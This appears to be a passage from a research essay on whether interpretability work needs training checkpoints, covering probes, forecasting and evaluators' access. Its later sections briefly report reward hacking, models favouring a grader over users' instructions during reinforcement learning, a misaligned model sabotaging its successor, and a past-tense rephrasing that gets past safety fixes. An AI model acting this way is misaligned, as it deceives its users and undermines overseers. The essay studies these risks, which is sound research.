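Hoogland and colleagues note that the grammatical attention patterns in Chen and colleagues' work emerged alongside a spike in two measures of model complexity other than the learning coefficient. This is further evidence that complexity changes when structure forms, from researchers who used a different kind of model.

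Ranadive and colleagues also needed checkpoints to find that the class-selective neurons in image classifiers are left over from early training. Leavitt and Morcos had earlier found that these neurons harm performance, without using checkpoints.

### Readable early, but rarely effective

Probes can also make a network look further developed than it is. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. For each of four kinds of task, Xun compared three things: how well a probe could read the answer from the residual stream, how well the model's output scores distinguished right from wrong, and whether adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed the answer.

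The first two used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint on, but the AUROC of the largest model's output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Adding the probe's direction had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, it did no more than adding random vectors of the same size. It made the answer worse in four early cases and improved it in one, the largest model at step 8,000. With 48 tests at this threshold, about two would differ from the random vectors by chance, so the single improvement is weak evidence that the direction helps.

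Adding the direction still made no clear difference in any of the six finished models, so the representations mostly never became causal, despite the paper's subtitle, "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal". The models may use the same information in some other way. In Othello-GPT, adding a probe's direction did change the moves as the rules require, so a direction that can be used to read information from a model can sometimes be used to control it too, but not always.

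The early readings also need a baseline from the untrained network. Xun's first checkpoint was step 1,000, so the study can't show when the answer became readable or whether a probe could have read it before training. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia 1B, a probe for bracket nesting depth already explained 86 per cent of the variance in the untrained network. For the distance back to the last open bracket, the figure rose from 3 to 68 per cent during training, so only this second result is good evidence that the model learned to represent something.

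Xun had fixed the main tests in advance, which is rare in this field. They tested whether control would develop at a consistent time during training or shift systematically with model size, and both results were inconclusive. A replication on OLMo 2 gave weaker results in the same direction. The safest conclusion is that information is readable inside these models well before their outputs reflect it. Showing this requires checkpoints, but the failure to steer the finished models can be shown without them.

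### Warnings after the fact

If internal changes reliably came before dangerous behaviour, developers could act before it appeared. The grammatical attention patterns did form before grammatical ability, and Barez and colleagues cite another study in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, shortly before it improved.

But their survey's main criticism is that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. As with the progress measures for grokking, researchers start from a finished mechanism, so they already know that a change happened and roughly when. Such evidence doesn't show how often the same signal would have raised a false alarm, or whether anyone would have recognised it at the time. Barez and colleagues extend the criticism to the learning coefficient, because researchers have so far matched its changes to known events only after training.

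Researchers could track the learning coefficient in a network that nobody has analysed because, unlike restricted and excluded loss, it doesn't require knowledge of the final algorithm. Murfet reported in 2023 that, in a small artificial model, the coefficient indicated a transition before training and test performance did. Neither point amounts to a successful forecast. Hoogland and colleagues found their stage boundaries by smoothing the coefficient's curve after the run, but a live system would have to recognise them without data from later in training.

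Researchers have made some genuine forecasts by other means:

- In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise before it finished training. Partly trained checkpoints of the model were better guides than smaller finished models. Biderman and colleagues now describe the method as insufficient and the problem as still open.
- Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much this lowered the level of general ability at which the skill appeared. From this they predicted whether the skill would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute.
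- Abahana and colleagues (2026) used statistics from training on human feedback, such as how varied a model's outputs were and how far it had moved from its starting point. These predicted later reward hacking, where a model's score rises while its answers get worse for people, with an AUROC of 0.82.
- Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned it would be afterwards.

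The first and third forecasts use training history but don't depend on identifying any internal mechanism. The second compares separate models, and the fourth uses a model's internals but only from before fine-tuning. So forecasting has improved, but little of this work yet supports the idea that watching mechanisms form gives useful warning.

A fair test of the learning coefficient would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would choose a rule for raising an alarm using one set of training runs, then apply it to new runs without looking at later checkpoints. They would count missed changes and false alarms, and compare the results with a forecast based only on the training step. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities usually appear at similar points across runs that differ only in random seed, although a few runs differ substantially. The learning coefficient would therefore add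 little to that forecast unless it also worked in the unusual runs.

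## Whether checkpoints were available, and how far six cases can be generalised

Researchers established four of the six results without using checkpoints. Their research questions explain this better than a lack of checkpoints does, because most of the researchers wanted to know what a finished model computes. For five of the six results, they had trained the model themselves or worked for the company that did. Checkpoints were clearly missing only for GPT-2 Small.

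### Who had checkpoints

| Result | Who trained the model | Checkpoints at the time | What researchers used them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The researchers, at Anthropic | Up to 200 per model in the 2022 study | Timing, and the link to in-context learning |
| Grokking | The researchers | Yes | The phases of training |
| Indirect object identification | OpenAI | None public for GPT-2 Small, but replicas had them from 2021 | Nothing |
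| Othello board | The researchers | They could have saved as many as they liked | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Anthropic, where the researchers worked | Within the developer's control | Nothing |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic, where the researchers worked | Within the developer's control | Nothing |

Developers routinely save checkpoints during long training runs so that they can restart after a failure. Anthropic therefore almost certainly had some for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, although its interpretability researchers may not have had easy access to them.

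Only two of the five teams that could have had checkpoints used them, so availability did not decide the matter. Some researchers also used checkpoints for one question and not for another. Nanda and colleagues worked out the addition algorithm from the final weights, then used checkpoints to see when it formed. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in finished models to see which ones matter for learning from examples, and used checkpoints only to see where those heads had come from.

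Pythia allows a fairer comparison because anyone can download its checkpoints. Huben and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to finished Pythia models to find out whether the resulting features are interpretable. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints from the same family to find out when features form.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a claim about when something formed needs checkpoints almost by definition, which partly guarantees that question and method will match. Researchers also tend to ask questions they can answer, and someone with only the final weights of GPT-2 Small is unlikely to ask when its name-mover heads appeared. Wang and colleagues could have used the replicas, but they would have had to find the circuit again in each one, since different heads do the same job in different runs. The lack of checkpoints probably did discourage work on training in that case.

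A lack of checkpoints can't explain why nobody seems to have tracked the Othello model's representation of the board through training, since the model is small enough that Rofin and colleagues trained one twice.

Checkpoints might still have added something to the studies that didn't use them. For example, nobody looking at the finished name-choosing circuit had predicted that models would prefer the wrong name at an earlier stage in training.

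### The open suites

When Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit in 2021, few language models had public checkpoints. The choice has grown since then:

| Suite | Released | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's GPT-2 replicas | 2021 | About 600 for each of ten runs, five small and five medium, with different seeds |
| Pythia | 2023 | 154 per model |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024 version) | 2024 | From 2 billion tokens to 3,048 billion |
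| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2024 | From 20 billion tokens to 5,117 billion |
| PolyPythias | 2025 | Further runs of the smaller Pythia models, including nine at 160 million parameters |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Copies from each main stage, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

Dahiya and Blondin describe Pythia's 154 checkpoints as the starting weights, ten copies saved at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one copy saved every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The PolyPythias runs change the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights, so researchers can check whether a sequence of events recurs across runs.

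In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra said that even companies that offer some internal access to their commercial models rarely include intermediate checkpoints. Access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

### What falls between two checkpoints

Checkpoints can only place an event between two saved copies of a model. After step 1,000, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart. In the official 160M model, measured accuracy at choosing the right name is lowest at step 2,000, but the true low point could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin trained their own version with a checkpoint every 50 steps and found the low point at step 2,850. The official checkpoints are too far apart to determine whether the low points in the two runs differ by 850 steps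 or by far fewer.

Pythia also has no official checkpoints between step 512 and step 1,000, where the regular checkpoints start. Ge and colleagues found that most new features begin to form at around step 1,000.

For the newer models, the checkpoints Xu examined are too sparse early in training to date induction heads precisely. Xu's dates of 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 10 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE are only upper limits. The previous checkpoint Xu examined was at 1.1 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 billion for OLMo, and OLMoE has no earlier public checkpoint. The circuit could therefore have formed at about 5 billion tokens in all three models.

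Expressing the dates as a share of training makes the comparison more confusing. The three limits are then 2.1 per cent for Pythia, 0.33 per cent for OLMo and 0.39 per cent for OLMoE. Pythia now looks the slowest, mostly because the other two models trained on at least ten times as much text.

Wide spacing can also make a change look more sudden than it was. In OLMo, the share of heads that put most of their attention on the first token rose from 7 per cent at 117 billion tokens to 70 per cent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in Xu's sample. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with a gradual rise in Pythia. But a steady rise between the two checkpoints would fit the data equally well, and the gap between them is almost half the length of Pythia's entire training run.

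### The cost of repeating an analysis

Saphra proposes in *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers who analyse a finished model should repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, and says this adds "very little overhead". The actual overhead depends on the analysis.

Xu tested every head by running 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or 512,000 tokens, through each checkpoint. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With a billion parameters, the test takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or ten seconds on a processor that performs 100 trillion per second. Ablating each of Pythia 1B's 128 heads in turn means running the test 128 more times. Training a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, at the other extreme, takes about 210 hours.

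| Analysis | One checkpoint | Ten checkpoints | 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every head | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Ablating every head separately | 22 minutes | 3.6 hours | 56 hours |
| Training a transcoder | 210 hours | 2,100 hours | 32,340 hours |

These rough figures cover computing time but not storage or downloads. At two bytes per parameter, all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B take up about 310 gigabytes, and those of Pythia 6.9B about 2.1 terabytes. Early checkpoints may also need different settings. In the first Pythia checkpoints, some attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, so Xu had to use 32-bit numbers.

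People's time can be a bigger constraint than computing. At the pace of Nanda's work on modular addition, analysing ten checkpoints of one tiny network by hand would take 15 weeks. That is a good reason to analyse the final network first and then track what it contains across earlier checkpoints with an automatic measure.

Researchers can save work by testing fewer checkpoints. If a circuit is absent at first, appears once and then stays, they can find when it appeared by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. But this method can miss changes that later reverse. Someone who checked only the first and last checkpoints of Pythia 160M would miss the dip in its accuracy at choosing names.

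So Saphra's estimate is about right for automatic tests of small models, but far too low for transcoders and for anything people have to interpret by hand.

### Six famous results

Six cases can't show what share of interpretability claims need checkpoints. These were chosen because they are famous, and a result is more likely to become famous if it offers a clear mechanism, which researchers can often find in final weights. Choosing six well-known papers about training would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. For example, researchers could not have discovered the fading of in-context learning or the growth of grammatical attention patterns without checkpoints.

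Choosing famous results also leaves out many that failed, such as those about selective neurons in image classifiers. Results that stay influential for years have usually survived some scrutiny, so a sample of them makes the study of finished models look more reliable than it is.

The six cases also have researchers in common. Anthropic researchers did the main work on induction heads and attribution graphs and much of the work on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda is an author of papers on induction heads, grokking and Othello. A habit shared by a few people, such as analysing the finished model first, could therefore explain much of the pattern.

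Later researchers have tested some of the results over training much more thoroughly than others. Several teams have followed induction heads and the choice of names through training, and their work added to both accounts. There is no comparable work on the Othello board or on attribution graphs over pretraining, so the fact that checkpoints haven't changed those accounts is very little evidence that they wouldn't.

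A different choice of papers would probably change the proportions of essential, corroborating and unused grades a lot. The link between the kind of claim and the evidence it needs should generalise better, because it depends on what final weights contain.

### Whether finished models are enough

Saphra accepts that some simple claims need only a finished model, but distrusts many of the causal tests that researchers run on finished models. *Interpretability Creationism* points out that an intervention puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training, where it can behave erratically. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if shutting off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network. Saphra expects a structure responsible for an ability to arise at the same time as the ability, so watching training provides a further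 check.

Checkpoints only partly solve the problem that interventions put a model in an unfamiliar state, because ablating a component in an early checkpoint does the same. Observing when changes occur during training avoids this and provides useful independent evidence, but many things change at once. A representation can also form well before it affects the model's answers, as He and colleagues found when they followed Pythia's output matrix. For a claim about the finished model, a gentler intervention, such as patching in activations from a similar sentence, may help more than a series of checkpoints.

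Biderman and colleagues have a more ambitious goal: a theory that lets developers predict a model's properties before training ends, step in when training goes wrong and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They don't consider these abilities sufficient, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. They also argue that statements such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" are at the wrong level, since the neurons and heads involved can change while the mechanism persists. Tigges and colleagues' work on name-choosing circuits supports this argument. However, a list of heads can still be what someone needs to edit a particular model.

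According to research that Biderman and colleagues cite, models memorise new passages most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. A developer could use this finding to decide when to introduce sensitive data, but could not discover it by studying only the finished model.

Biderman and colleagues' use of induction heads is less convincing. They call the link between induction heads and in-context learning a success for training analysis, and say researchers can be confident in such a link once they have confirmed it throughout training and in different settings. That is fair for small attention-only models, but for large models the more direct evidence came later, from ablations of finished models.

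People who favour concentrating on finished models point out that these are the models in use, and that the final weights determine how they behave. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to know what it does now. A leftover component with no current function matters little to that decision, and ablation can often identify it without any training history.

Nanda held a moderate version of this view around the time of the grokking paper. Nanda thought training was worth studying, partly because researchers who understand circuits should be able to explain puzzles like grokking, but cared more about understanding finished frontier models and doubted that this required knowing how they had trained. A network is hard enough to understand without also studying how it changes over time, and work on training might help people build better models sooner without making those models any easier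 to understand. Nanda also accepted that this could be the wrong priority if models turn out to be full of vestigial parts.

Some safety researchers argue that because companies are already deploying models, fixes applied after training can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that such fixes are often necessary, but point out that they fail easily. Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round one. Current fixes are therefore brittle, but this doesn't show that studying training will lead to better ones, which is still mostly a hope.

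The two sides disagree less about evidence than about how researchers should spend their time. The six results support Nanda's advice to understand the final network first when the goal is to work out what a model does. Researchers who want to prevent an unwanted mechanism from forming need more than a finished model, however well they understand it. When a test takes ten seconds per checkpoint, they have little reason not to follow Saphra's proposal as well.

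### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, independent evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI made a partial exception for o3, giving outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey. It also gave assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5. A few early checkpoints are useful for testing, but they don't form a series saved throughout training. As late as June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and one variant through an API. API access lets evaluators send prompts and read the output, but not examine the network's activations.

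In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argued for earlier access to models. Some recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. A misaligned model in use only inside the company that built it could also try to sabotage its successor. Apollo wants to test early checkpoints because they can do harm themselves, whereas Saphra wants to study them because they help to explain the finished model.

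In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can receive "model checkpoints" and other internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. The details differ by group. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR.

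| Evaluator | Developer | Access to intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Yes: selected training checkpoints |
| METR | OpenAI | Yes: samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Likely: its task includes monitoring training runs |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Not among its listed terms |
| METR | Anthropic | Possible: "employee-like" access could include them |

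Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If similar limits applied to intermediate checkpoints, evaluators could learn a great deal from them that other researchers could not check.

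METR's checkpoints at OpenAI come from a reinforcement learning run, which begins after pretraining. They could show whether bad behaviour increases during the run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts a trend of this kind that Apollo and OpenAI have already found, in which models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. But METR's checkpoints can't show how the model's features and circuits first formed in pretraining. With only one run, METR also can't tell which changes would happen again with another random seed.

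Goodfire's work comes closest to developmental interpretability. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, its researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can use the findings to change how they train the models. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.
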